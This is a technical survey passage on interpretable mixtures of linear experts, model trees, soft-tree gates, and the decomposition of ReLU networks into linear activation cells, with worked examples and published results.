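Developers of large language models often prevent collapse with penalties for unequal workloads. Such a penalty can make a small mixture harder to read, because each surplus expert it keeps in use is another formula to check. In *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026) fitted more experts than their artificial data contained. When the overall weight of each expert was free to vary, the mixture concentrated its weight on about the true number of experts,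 and they could delete the rest without losing accuracy. Load-balancing penalties spread the work across all the experts and removed this advantage.

Concentration on one expert can also be appropriate. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues found that their mixture of trees usually reduces itself to one tree when a single tree fits the data well. A collapse caused by a poor starting point looks the same. Training from several starting points and comparing the result with a single expert fitted on its own helps to distinguish the two.

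### Why the best partition is hard to find

Even when every expert is used, training can stop at a poor solution. For example, if three clusters of data need three different lines and two of the three experts start in the same cluster, those two may share it while the third fits a single compromise line to the other two clusters. A small change to any one expert then makes the fit worse, so neither EM nor gradient descent will move away from this solution.

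Extra experts make such accidents less likely. Candocia and colleagues prove that gradient-based EM can train the gate and linear experts together to nearly any accuracy if training starts with enough experts. They believe this is the first such guarantee for joint training on the likelihood. For $m$ equally common clusters, the required number of experts grows like $m \log m$, because the starting positions are random and every cluster must get at least one. With ten clusters, it takes about 29 random draws on average to hit them all.

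The guarantee holds only under strict conditions. The inputs have to form round, widely separated clusters, each with its own linear formula, so houses spread evenly along both banks of a river would not qualify. The proof also assumes unlimited data and experts that start from a local least-squares fit, although experts that started at random did nearly as well in the experiments. The guarantee covers how well the mixture reproduces the data, but several fitted experts may share one true formula.

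No fast method can guarantee the best answer in general, unless P equals NP. In *On the complexity of piecewise affine system identification*, Lauer (2015) proves that finding the piecewise linear model with the smallest error is NP-hard for a linear gate and hard routing, even with two experts. The proof starts from the well-known puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Lauer gives each number its own feature and places two points on that feature's axis, arranged like the V above, so that an expert's slope there must be $+1$ or $-1$. Two more points can be fitted exactly only if the numbers, with those signs, sum to zero. A program that always found the best two-expert model would therefore solve the puzzle.

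The difficulty comes more from the number of features and experts than from the amount of data. A flat boundary can divide a set of points in only a limited number of ways, so an exact algorithm can try each division and fit the experts by least squares. For $N$ data points, $d$ features and $n$ experts, the number of divisions grows like $N^{dn(n-1)/2}$. With one feature and two experts the exponent is 1, which is manageable. With five features and three experts it is 15, so a thousand data points would give roughly $10^{45}$ divisions. The problem is still hard without the gate. *On the complexity of switching linear regression* (2015) gives a matching proof for models in which any point may belong to any expert, regardless of its location.

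Exact methods have since become practical in narrow cases. *Polynomial-Time Solvability of the Multi-Dimensional Slope Change Problem* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the best single breakpoint shared by several time series, in under a tenth of a second for up to ten million observations. The complexity of fitting several shared breakpoints is still unknown. In *Change-Point Detection via Piecewise Linear Fitting Using MIP* (2026), a general-purpose optimiser fitted separate lines to 500 points of one series. The fastest version took under a second to fit two lines and more than ten minutes to fit six. Dynamic programming can solve this one-variable problem much faster, but it needs the points to have a natural order, which data with many features lack.

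Most mixtures therefore rely on methods that alternate between fitting the regions and fitting the formulas. According to *Template-Based Piecewise Affine Regression* (2023), the common methods of this type do not guarantee finding a piecewise linear model with the fewest pieces. A user can train from many starting points and keep the best result, but usually cannot know how much better the best possible partition would be. The explanations are still exact, because they describe whichever model the training produced.

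### Soft training and hard use

EM and the loss of Ismail and colleagues both train a soft mixture, but interpretable mixtures usually predict with one expert. The likelihood keeps this mismatch fairly small, because each expert has to match the whole outcome on its own. In the four-point example after one round, the correct value at $x=-1$ is 1. Expert 1 alone predicts 0.86 and the weighted average predicts 0.53, so hard routing is more accurate there.

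Hard routing does worse than averaging when the features do not show which expert applies. Suppose that, for some group of inputs, the outcome is 0 in 60 per cent of cases and 10 in the other 40 per cent, and that one expert predicts each value. A well-trained gate will give the experts weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted average of their predictions is 4, which has a mean squared error of 24, whereas hard routing always predicts 0 and has a mean squared error of 40.

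Soft training also affects the experts' formulas. In the example, expert 1's slope depended partly on the point at $x=1$, which had a weight of 0.27 even though expert 2 handles that side. Retraining the gate with the experts frozen doesn't remove this influence. Refitting each expert on only the examples in its own region would remove it, but would lose the steadier estimates that Jordan and Jacobs wanted from soft splits.

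Training with hard choices from the beginning does not necessarily solve the problem. On the Rossmann dataset, Ismail and colleagues tried the Switch gate, a design from language models that sends each training example to one expert. Its error was 2,840. Another design from language models, which blends a few experts during training, had an error of 1,575 when restricted to one expert at prediction time, and their own method with a linear gate had an error of 1,299. This is only one dataset, and their method had been tuned for it, but the Switch gate's error was much higher than the other two.

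### Mixtures of trees

An ordinary decision tree has no useful gradient, because a small change in a threshold usually leaves every prediction the same. Ismail and colleagues get around this with soft trees, which blend the outputs of their branches. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues keep ordinary trees and use a version of EM.

In each round, Mixture of Decision Trees first trains every tree on the examples, weighted by the gate. It then computes each tree's responsibility by multiplying its gate weight by the probability it gives to the true class, and rescales the responsibilities to sum to one. If the gate gives three trees weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the trees give the true class probabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the responsibilities are 0.753, 0.194 and 0.054. Standard EM would weight the training examples by these responsibilities, which depend on the true class. Weighting by the gate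 alone has the advantage of matching later use, when the gate must choose a tree without seeing the true class.

The gate update replaces the logistic regression with something cheaper. Let $X$ hold the features of all examples, $R$ the responsibilities, $G$ the current gate weights and $V$ the gate's coefficients. The algorithm fits the gap between $R$ and $G$ by least squares and takes a step of size $\eta$ in that direction:

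$$B = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top (R - G), \qquad V_{\text{new}} = V + \eta B.$$

On the four points above, a step of size 1 puts expert 1 ahead by 0.48 per unit of $x$, about a third of the 1.42 that the full logistic regression gives. The shortcut takes more rounds, but for fixed responsibilities it stops only at the logistic regression's solution, because $B$ is zero exactly when that regression's gradient is zero.

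Chatterjee and colleagues later supplied a guarantee for this update. They prove that a step raises the gate's part of $Q$ by at least

$$\left(\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\right)\lVert XB \rVert^2,$$

which is positive for any step size between 0 and 2 unless $B$ is already zero. The proof requires that no feature be a linear combination of the others. Coding every category of a variable as its own column, next to an intercept, violates this condition, though dropping one column per variable restores it.

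They conclude that the whole procedure is a valid generalised EM algorithm, but the theorem covers only the gate, not the experts. A tree chooses its splits greedily to make the groups purer, and the retrained tree is not guaranteed to have a higher weighted likelihood than the old one. The total likelihood could therefore fall in a round even when the gate improves.

In the original 2022 experiments, a mixture of three depth-two trees with a two-feature gate beat single trees of up to depth four on six of eight datasets. On a dataset of faults in steel plates, the mixture classified 68 per cent correctly, against 61 per cent for the deepest single tree and 78 per cent for a forest of 100 trees. On students' exam results it reached only 45 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for a single tree of depth three. Letting the gate use all the features helped substantially on only one dataset, where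 accuracy in rating cars rose from 78 to 88 per cent. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues ran 500 trials per dataset to tune the mixture but used default settings for the competing trees and forests, which gave the mixture an advantage.

### Do different kinds of expert help?

Chatterjee and colleagues let the gate choose among three kinds of expert. The first is a tree. The second is a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples. The third is a quadratic discriminant, which models each class as an elliptical cloud and can draw curved boundaries. The support vector machine produces a score instead of a probability, so an extra calibration step converts it to one. With trees of depth two, their results on real data, in per cent correct, were as follows:

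| Dataset | Random forest | Trees only | Mixed experts | Main experts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 94 | 93 | 95 | tree 62%, quadratic 38% |
| Breast cancer | 94 | 92 | 91 | tree 53%, quadratic 47% |
| Gym | 94 | 94 | 93 | tree 100% |
| Adult income | 79 | 78 | 85 | linear 90% |
| Wine | 99 | 93 | 94 | quadratic 50%, tree 50% |
| Voting records | 96 | 94 | 95 | quadratic 50%, tree 48% |
| Sonar | 80 | 69 | 71 | quadratic 67%, tree 33% |
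| Rice | 92 | 92 | 93 | tree 42%, quadratic 34%, linear 24% |

Most of the differences between trees and mixed experts are one or two points, which is within the variation between random splits of the data. The gain on Adult is large, but the 85 per cent accuracy may come from a single linear classifier. When one expert handled over 90 per cent of cases, Chatterjee and colleagues also trained that expert alone and reported whichever accuracy was higher. Trees of depth three, without any other kind of expert, also reached 85 per cent.

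The artificial datasets show the same pattern more clearly. Mixed experts beat trees by three to six points on three of them, and each time the gate relied entirely on the quadratic expert. On a dataset with a kinked boundary, the gate gave substantial shares to all three kinds of expert, and the mixture reached 91 to 94 per cent, compared with 92 to 94 for trees alone. The benefit seems to come from choosing a suitable type of model for the whole dataset, which an analyst could do by fitting each type once and comparing them.

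The quadratic experts also weaken the claim to interpretability. With two classes and $p$ features, the formula for a quadratic discriminant's boundary has $1 + p + p(p+1)/2$ terms: a constant, the features themselves, and all their squares and products. The four measurements in Iris give 15 terms, and the 13 in Wine give 105. The 60 features in the sonar data give 1,891, with only 156 training examples to estimate them, and the quadratic expert handled two thirds of the cases. Its formula is still an exact explanation, but nobody could follow it. A quadratic expert would stay readable if it used only two features, a restriction that Brüggenjürgen and colleagues offer for their gate. Its boundary would then be a curve that fits on a plot.

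## Can a decision tree do the routing?

Explaining why a linear gate chose one of 20 experts can take 19 comparisons, each involving every feature. A decision tree can assign inputs with a few short questions instead. In a model tree, these questions serve as the gate and the leaves serve as the experts. Each question compares one feature with a threshold, and the answers lead to a leaf whose linear formula makes the prediction. A balanced tree with 20 leaves needs at most five questions per input. Each input reaches only one leaf (hard routing), so the formula is an exact explanation within its leaf. The path to the leaf also shows how far each feature can change before a different formula applies.

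Chatterjee and colleagues suggest tree-based gates as future work for their mixture, because a linear gate may be too restrictive when the true boundaries are strongly curved. Model trees are almost as old as mixtures of experts.

### How M5 grows a model tree

Quinlan (1992) introduced the best-known algorithm, M5, which grows the tree first and chooses the formulas afterwards. At each node it tries the possible thresholds on every feature and keeps the one that most reduces the spread of the outcomes,

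$$\Delta = \mathrm{sd}(T) - \sum_i \frac{|T_i|}{|T|}\,\mathrm{sd}(T_i),$$

where $T$ is the set of training examples at the node, the $T_i$ are the groups after the split, and sd is the standard deviation of the outcome.

M5 then fits a linear formula at every node and simplifies it. The error on the training examples underestimates the error on new ones, so M5 multiplies it by $(n+v)/(n-v)$ for a formula with $v$ coefficients and $n$ examples. Dropping a term usually raises the training error but lowers the factor, so a shorter formula can have a lower estimated error. With four coefficients, the factor is 1.08 for 100 examples and 5 for six examples. Small leaves therefore tend to get very short formulas, sometimes only a constant. Finally, M5 works upwards from the bottom of the tree and replaces a subtree with the formula at its top node wherever that formula has the lower estimated error.

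Neighbouring leaves can still disagree sharply at their border, and M5 reduces the jumps by smoothing. It passes a leaf's prediction $p$ up the tree and mixes it at each node with the prediction $q$ of that node's own formula:

$$p' = \frac{np + kq}{n+k},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples at the node below and $k$ is a constant, 15 by default. Suppose a leaf for the old town gives 220 thousand euros for the ten-year-old house and the formula for the whole city gives 300 thousand. If the leaf has only 15 sales, the smoothed price is 260 thousand. If it has 1,000 sales, the price is 221 thousand.

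Smoothing averages several formulas, as soft routing does, but the explanation stays accurate. The weights depend on the number of sales in the leaf, not on the features of the house, so they are constant throughout the leaf. The average is therefore a single linear formula there, and its coefficients are the model's true slopes. The user only needs to read the smoothed formula instead of the original, though it may contain more terms.

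M5's weakness is that it chooses splits without using the formulas in the leaves. In the invented city, prices run evenly from 200 to 400 thousand on both banks, so a split at the river leaves the standard deviation at 57.7 thousand and is worthless by M5's criterion. A split at an age of about 17 years lowers it to 56.4 thousand, so M5 starts there. It then needs at least four leaves to reproduce the prices exactly, although two would be enough with a split at the river. The criterion works better if the groups also differ in their average outcome, as they often do in real data.

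### Splitting where the coefficients drift

Model-based recursive partitioning, which Zeileis, Hothorn and Hornik published in 2008, fits the formula first and uses it to look for splits. Zeileis and Hothorn, in *Parties, Models, Mobsters*, describe a later implementation with the same four steps:

1. Fit one model to all the data.
2. Test whether its coefficients are stable along each candidate variable.
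3. If they are not, split on the variable with the clearest instability.
4. Repeat the procedure in each part.

The test uses each example's contribution to the equations that determine the coefficients. For the slope of a least-squares line, this is the example's error multiplied by its input. The contributions add up to zero over all the data. The test sorts the data by another variable and tracks the running total of the contributions. If the slope is the same everywhere, the total stays close to zero, apart from chance variation. If the slope changes along that variable, the total moves further from zero than chance would explain.

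In the city, the first fit is the flat line at 300 thousand euros. The error multiplied by the age averages +1,667 on the west bank and −1,667 on the east bank (in thousands of euros times years). If we add up these products from west to east, the total rises steadily until the river and then falls back to zero. Sorting by age instead reveals no pattern, because the errors on the two banks cancel at every age. The river therefore stands out as the place to split, although M5's criterion gives that split no value.

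According to RDocumentation's *Model-based Recursive Partitioning*, the algorithm picks the variable with the smallest p-value (the probability of a drift at least this large if the coefficients were stable). It then searches for the cut on that variable that minimises the model's training objective, refits the model on each side and tests again. In the city example, it cuts at the river, finds two stable formulas and stops.

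The test also makes small leaves less common, since it rarely finds convincing evidence of drift in a group with few examples. However, with 20 irrelevant variables and a 5 per cent threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent if the tests were independent. The software therefore adjusts the p-values for the number of variables by default. Users can choose which variables may split the data and which appear in the formulas. For example, an analyst could split the data by location and use age only in the price formulas.

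### Diagonal boundaries and single thresholds

A tree that tests one feature at a time cannot draw a slanted border, so it approximates one with a staircase. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that has to leave a square grid through a door on the left or the right. The best rule is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. A single tree needed 9 nodes to express this rule on a five-by-five grid and 21 on a ten-by-ten grid. A mixture with a linear gate learned the border $1.06x + 1.11y = 4$ on the smaller grid, with one expert that always goes left and another that always goes right. It needed only one comparison at every grid size.

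On a continuous square with evenly spread inputs, a staircase never matches the diagonal exactly. The best staircase with $L$ leaves puts a share of $1/(2L)$ of the inputs on the wrong side. Two leaves misplace a quarter of the inputs, and reducing this to 1 per cent takes 50 leaves. If each side really has one linear formula, the tree must estimate that formula about 25 times, each time from a small part of the data. The reader then sees 50 regions where the data have two, and the coefficients of leaves on the same side differ only because of noise.

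The tree has the advantage when the border follows a single feature. Suppose a household's electricity use falls with the outdoor temperature below 15 degrees, when the heating is on, and is constant above that. A tree can ask whether it is colder than 15 degrees. A linear gate could express the same rule, but training on limited data will usually leave some weight on other features. It might choose the warm-weather expert when

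$$\text{temperature} + 0.04 \times \text{humidity} - 0.10 \times \text{wind} > 17.$$

At 60 per cent humidity and a wind speed of 4, the switch happens at 15 degrees, and at 100 per cent humidity it happens at 13.4. This rule is as exact as the tree's question, but its temperature threshold depends on the humidity and the wind. A penalty that pushes small gate coefficients to zero would help, but the tree doesn't need one.

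### Growing the tree greedily or all at once

M5 and model-based partitioning are both greedy, meaning that they choose one split at a time and do not revisit it, even when later splits make another choice look better. The alternative is to minimise the total prediction error over all splits and formulas together. *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees* (2025) does this with mixed-integer programming, an exact search method for problems that include yes-or-no choices, and compares the results with M5P, a later version of M5. The following results for six regression datasets are averages over 30 runs. An error of 1 matches always predicting the average outcome, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

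| Dataset | Error, optimised tree | Error, M5P | Leaves, optimised tree | Leaves, M5P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.2 ± 0.6 | 3.2 ± 3.8 |
| PwLinear | 0.36 | 0.34 | 2.1 ± 0.7 | 2.0 ± 0.0 |
| CPU | 0.14 | 0.19 | 2.9 ± 0.9 | 2.7 ± 0.6 |
| Yacht | 0.09 | 0.08 | 3.8 ± 0.6 | 5.4 ± 1.2 |
| AutoMpg | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.3 ± 1.0 | 4.3 ± 1.7 |
| Vineyard | 0.42 | 0.49 | 3.9 ± 0.5 | 18.1 ± 5.2 |

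Joint optimisation did not clearly improve accuracy. Each method had the lower error on three of the six datasets, and the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Joint optimisation did produce smaller trees on four of the datasets. On Vineyard, the optimised tree used four formulas instead of about 18 and had a slightly lower error.

M5P produces many leaves partly because of its settings. The version in Weka, a widely used software package, allows leaves with as few as four examples by default. A formula with three features and an intercept can usually fit four examples perfectly, whatever the outcomes are, so dropping terms and smoothing are the only protections against fitting pure noise in such a leaf.

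On the same four datasets, the size of the M5P tree also varied more from run to run than that of the optimised tree. Trees with different leaf counts must have different splits, though equal counts would not prove that the splits were the same. Greedy trees are unstable when two splits are almost equally good, because a few examples can decide between them and every later split depends on the result. In the city, M5 would give a cut at 83 years the same score as one at 17, so two samples of sales could easily produce trees with different first splits. Joint optimisation removes the dependence on early choices, but two whole trees can still score almost equally well. A few new examples usually change a linear gate's coefficients only slightly, though retraining it from another starting point can produce entirely different regions.

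Recent model trees often split on several features at once to keep the tree small. *Hinge Regression Trees and HRT-Boost* (2026) splits on a weighted sum of the features. It improves each split by fitting two linear formulas by least squares with the partition fixed, then updating the partition. On concrete-strength data, its tree had a depth of 3 and an average of 5.8 leaves. CART, the classic regression tree with a constant in each leaf, had a depth of 11.2, 113 leaves and a higher error. The hinge tree was also often among the most accurate in a comparison that included M5.

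The hinge tree is smaller and much easier to read as a whole, but CART may explain a single prediction more simply. The concrete data have eight inputs, so a hinge-tree prediction can involve three tests with nine coefficients each and then a formula with nine more, for a total of 36 numbers. A CART prediction needs at most about eleven single-feature tests.

*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) also uses slanted splits and linear leaves, and treats learning both together as the main difficulty in regression. The trees in *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) have low-degree polynomials in their leaves, which can follow a curve without further splits but are harder to interpret than linear formulas. *A Powerful Random Forest Featuring Linear Extensions (RaFFLE)* (2025) combines many trees with linear formulas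 into a forest, so no single leaf explains a prediction.

### Soft trees as gates

A soft tree makes joint training possible with ordinary gradient descent. In the version that *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* (2026) uses, node $n$ sends a share

$$g_n(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_n^\top x + b_n)}}$$

of each input to the right and the rest to the left. A leaf's weight is the product of the shares along its path, and the prediction is the weighted average over all leaves.

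Frosst and Hinton popularised such trees in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017). They fix the tree's size in advance, then train all its parameters at once. They call the model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots" because it is structured like Jordan and Jacobs's hierarchical mixture, but each leaf gives the same answer for every input. They also sharpen the decisions to keep them from becoming very soft.

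Sharpening matters because uncertainty compounds along a path. If every node sends 90 per cent of an input towards the main leaf, that leaf has 73 per cent of the weight after three levels and only 53 per cent after six. The other 47 per cent is on leaves outside the path the reader sees. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trained a soft tree with 64 leaves and 445 parameters on a problem with only two input features. The tree classified much better than hard trees and almost as well as a neural network, but according to the paper it offered little or no interpretability.

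In November 2025, Schwab and Schneider proposed a mixture that uses a soft decision tree to route inputs to additive networks. An additive network has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so a user can plot each feature's contribution as a curve. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that an additive network cannot represent interactions between features. In the city, it would have to use one age curve for both banks and end up with the flat line again. A tree that sends the two banks to different additive experts solves this problem, and each expert is still a set of simple curves.

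If several experts contribute to a prediction, the combination has the same weakness as other soft mixtures, because the curves no longer show the whole effect of a feature. Cheng and colleagues cite Schwab and Schneider's model when they warn that joint training can make the decision logic complex, so that it becomes hard to tell whether the router, the experts or their interaction produced a prediction. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) instead places the gate inside the additive model, where each feature has several networks and the gate combines them according to the context. This allows interactions, but a feature no longer has one fixed curve.

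### A linear gate over trees

MoËT reverses the arrangement by using a linear gate to choose among decision trees. The gate produces slanted borders and the trees provide single-feature rules, as in the later Mixture of Decision Trees. Vasic and colleagues, who published a journal version in 2022, wanted to verify the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They trained a neural network to do a task, then trained the mixture to imitate the network's actions.

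Training follows expectation-maximisation. Each tree weights each example by the tree's responsibility for it, both when choosing splits and when estimating the probabilities in its leaves. If a leaf holds one "left" example with responsibility 0.9 and one "right" example with responsibility 0.1, it predicts "left" with 90 per cent probability.

On CartPole, where a cart has to move left or right to keep a pole upright, the best mixture consisted of two experts that each always give the same answer. The whole policy fits on one line:

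$$2.18\,c + 7.22\,\dot{c} + 20.64\,\theta + 25.33\,\dot{\theta} > -1,$$

where $c$ is the position of the cart, $\theta$ is the angle of the pole in radians, and the dots mark their speeds. The cart goes right if the condition holds and left otherwise. The gate does all the predicting here, which would make the explanation empty if the gate were a neural network, but this gate is readable. It even reveals a quirk of the policy. If everything is centred and still, the cart goes right, and a motionless pole has to lean almost 3 degrees to the left before the cart goes left.

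This policy earned the maximum reward and chose the same action as the network more than 99 per cent of the time. The best single tree also earned the maximum, but it needed a depth of 6 and agreed with the network 97 per cent of the time. On a simulated moon landing, a hard-routed mixture earned a reward of over 260, against about 215 for the best single tree and 191 for the network that both imitated. Vasic and colleagues selected these models from many candidates by their measured reward, which tends to inflate the selected models' scores. When they ran the selected models again, the mixtures still beat the single trees in most cases.

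Hard routing also makes verification practical. Vasic and colleagues used Z3, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Z3 handles the exponentials in a softmax badly, but hard routing only needs to identify the expert with the largest softmax weight. That expert always has the largest linear score too, so they could leave out the exponentials without changing the policy. They used Z3 to search for a starting state from which the pole would tilt too far, and it found none for any of the policies they tested. The proofs cover only ten time steps and a linear approximation of the physics. Checking took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight, and the number of experts affected the time more than the depth of the trees did.

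The explanation is exact because the mixture replaces the network as the controller. In a master's thesis, Loibl instead uses model-based trees to approximate a black box region by region. The black box still makes the predictions, so the formulas are post hoc explanations.

*SMoSE* (Vincze and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to tasks with continuous actions, such as the forces on a simulated robot's joints. One shallow expert makes each decision. Reinforcement learning trains the experts and a readable router directly, with load balancing to keep all the experts in use. The model outperformed recent interpretable methods on six benchmark tasks and came closer than they did to the best uninterpretable ones. Vincze and colleagues also distil the router into decision trees to make it easier to read. As with the explanatory gate of Cheng and colleagues, the trees are guaranteed to explain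 the routing exactly only if they do the routing themselves.

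## Can the regions be taken from a trained neural network?

The mixtures and model trees described so far have to search for their regions, and the search can end at a poor partition. One common type of neural network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), already contains a partition. A ReLU passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the network consists of linear pieces. The network as a whole is a black box, but anyone with access to its weights can compute the piece that applies to a given input. Several research groups have tried to turn these pieces into the regions of an interpretable mixture.

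### A two-unit network by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = 1 + 2h_1 - 3h_2.$$

At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, the two units receive 0.8 and 0.2. Both numbers are positive, so both units are on and pass their inputs through unchanged. Substituting them gives

$$f = 1 + 2(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 3(x_1 - x_2) = -1 - x_1 + 5x_2,$$

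which equals 2 at this point. The same formula holds for every input that switches both units on. A unit that is off adds nothing, so each on-off pattern has its own formula.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Inputs with this pattern | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and $x_1 > x_2$ | $-1 - x_1 + 5x_2$ |
| on | off | $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and $x_1 \le x_2$ | $-1 + 2x_1 + 2x_2$ |
| off | on | $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ and $x_1 > x_2$ | $1 - 3x_1 + 3x_2$ |
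| off | off | $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ and $x_1 \le x_2$ | $1$ |

The inputs that share a pattern form an activation cell. The network is therefore equivalent to a hard-routed mixture of four linear experts, with the on-off pattern as the gate. Unlike the experts of an ordinary mixture, the formulas of two neighboring cells always give the same value at their border. On the line $x_1 = x_2$, for example, the first two formulas in the table both give $-1 + 4x_1$.

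The formula gives the exact effect of changing an input as long as the pattern stays the same. From the starting point, raising $x_2$ by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the output. When $x_2$ reaches 1, unit 2 switches off and the slope for $x_2$ drops from 5 to 2. Raising $x_2$ to 1.3 therefore gives 3.6, whereas the original formula would give 4.5. The slope for $x_1$ also changes at this border, from $-1$ to $+2$.

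Deeper networks work the same way. Let $W_l$ and $b_l$ be the weights and constants of layer $l$, and let $D_l$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in that layer that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. A network with two hidden layers then computes

$$f(x) = W_3 D_2 \big( W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 \big) + b_3,$$

so its coefficients within the cell are $W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1$. While the earlier units keep their states, the input to each later unit is also linear in $x$. Each on-off condition is therefore a linear inequality, which makes every cell convex with flat sides.

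### Exact formulas for single inputs

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact in a method called OpenBox. The method runs an input through the network, records which units are on, and multiplies out the matrices to get the formula the network used for its prediction. It also lists the inequalities that define the cell, which explain why that formula applies, and removes the redundant ones.

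A network with $N$ hidden units has $2^N$ possible patterns, but real inputs produce far fewer. One network that Chu and colleagues tested had 22 hidden units, which allow about 4.2 million patterns, but its 20,000 training points produced only 266. How a network is trained also affects the number. A network that distinguished pictures of ankle boots from bags used 78 patterns. When Chu and colleagues forced its weights to be non-negative and mostly zero, it used 3 and still classified 99.9 per cent of the test pictures correctly. The task was easy, though, since logistic regression reached 99.7 per cent.

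*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) computes the same formula with a method called Re3. The paper compares Re3 with LIME, a post hoc method that fits a linear model to a black box's outputs on random variations of an input. Over 50 runs with different random seeds, Re3 always ranked the features in the same order, while LIME's rankings of spam email features had an average correlation of only 0.09 between runs. Re3 is stable because it uses no random sampling, but retraining the network could still change all the cells.

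Barua and colleagues also measured how far an input can move before its formula stops applying. With three hidden layers and features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, half of the test flowers in the Iris dataset were within 0.109 of a border, and a tenth were within 0.012. These distances are approximate because the calculation divides a unit's input by the length of that unit's weight vector, which gives the distance in the original features only for the first layer. For later layers, it gives a distance in the outputs of the previous layer. Calculating the exact distance requires the unit's coefficients on the original features, which the multiplied-out matrices provide.

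### Thousands of tiny cells

An exact formula for one input is of little use as a summary if nearly every input has its own formula. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in a network trained on data from the credit-scoring company FICO. The network had four hidden layers of 40 units, and its roughly 7,900 training examples occupied 7,423 cells. Of these cells, 98.2 per cent contained either a single example or only examples with the same outcome. Comparing two borrowers would usually mean comparing two different formulas with 35 coefficients each.

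Sudjianto and colleagues question whether the formulas are reliable in such small cells. A single borrower cannot determine 35 coefficients, so the coefficients come almost entirely from weights that the network fitted to other borrowers. The 2021 paper *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* treats the cells as clusters of the dataset, each with its own feature importances, but this gives a useful overview only if the clusters are few and large.

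The fragmentation is worse in deeper networks. In the tests by Barua and colleagues, spam data occupied 195 cells in a network with one hidden layer and 1,981 in a network with three. The test emails fell into 507 cells of the deeper network, and 235 of those cells contained no training email. So for many new emails, the exact explanation was a formula the network had never used during training. Networks trained on raw pixels of handwritten digits had almost one cell per image.

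### Merging the cells

Sudjianto and colleagues merged neighbouring cells with similar coefficients and fitted a new linear model to each merged region. They report accuracy on the FICO data as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Over 100 repetitions, merging left an average of only 1.55 regions, and the AUC rose slightly from 0.800 to 0.805, so one or two logistic regressions did as well as thousands of cells. On artificial data in which one class formed a circle around the other, merging left about nine regions and the AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.872.

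In a study of home loans, merging reduced 62 cells to three regions and raised the AUC on new cases from 0.832 to 0.839. About 46 per cent of the borrowers in the largest region defaulted, compared with 90 and 15 per cent in the other two, so assignment to either of the smaller regions already predicts much of the outcome. Although each expert is a short formula, the assignment is still hard to interpret, because the gate is the original neural network plus a lookup table that maps its cells to the merged regions.

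Seo, Lin and Li (2021), in *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks*, take both data and regions from the network. They want to group inputs for which the features have the same relationship to the outcome. They cannot estimate that relationship from a single training example, which has only one outcome, but a trained network can predict outcomes for any number of similar inputs.

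Seo and colleagues' method clusters the outputs of each hidden layer and groups the inputs that share a cluster at every layer. It then merges groups for which the network's predictions behave alike and fits a linear model to each merged region. It fits these models to real examples and to simulated ones whose outcomes are the network's predictions. The resulting mixture makes its own predictions, so its formulas are not post hoc explanations of the network. The researchers concede that the network's accuracy mostly sets an upper limit on the mixture's.

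Two of them, Seo and Li, continued this work in 2024 with SEE-Net, which pairs a guiding deep network with a shallow one that is equivalent to a two-layer mixture of linear models. In *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net*, they suggest that interpretable models may lag behind deep networks more because of inadequate training methods than because of their structure.

According to Cheng and colleagues, both methods cluster the numerical outputs of the hidden units instead of their on-off patterns. Two inputs in the same activation cell can therefore end up in different regions, even though the network applies the same formula to both.

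### How REALM builds its regions

REALM, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in September 2026, clusters the on-off patterns themselves. It starts with distillation, which means training one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). For tabular data, the teacher has two hidden layers and the student has a single layer of 256 units. When the target $y$ is a number, the student's loss on one example is

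$$0.7\,(f_S - f_T)^2 + 0.3\,(f_S - y)^2,$$

where $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the outputs of the student and the teacher.

A wide, shallow student network can imitate a deep teacher well and has far fewer cells. Even so, with eight features, 256 flat boundaries can create about 400 trillion cells, so REALM needs to merge them.

Each input now has a pattern $s$ of 256 zeros and ones. REALM learns a centre $\mu_k$ for each region and measures the distance

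$$D_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[1 + (\omega - 1)s_j\big]\,(s_j - \mu_{kj})^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of units and $\omega$ gives extra weight to mismatches on units that are on. The weight of region $k$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta D_k}$.

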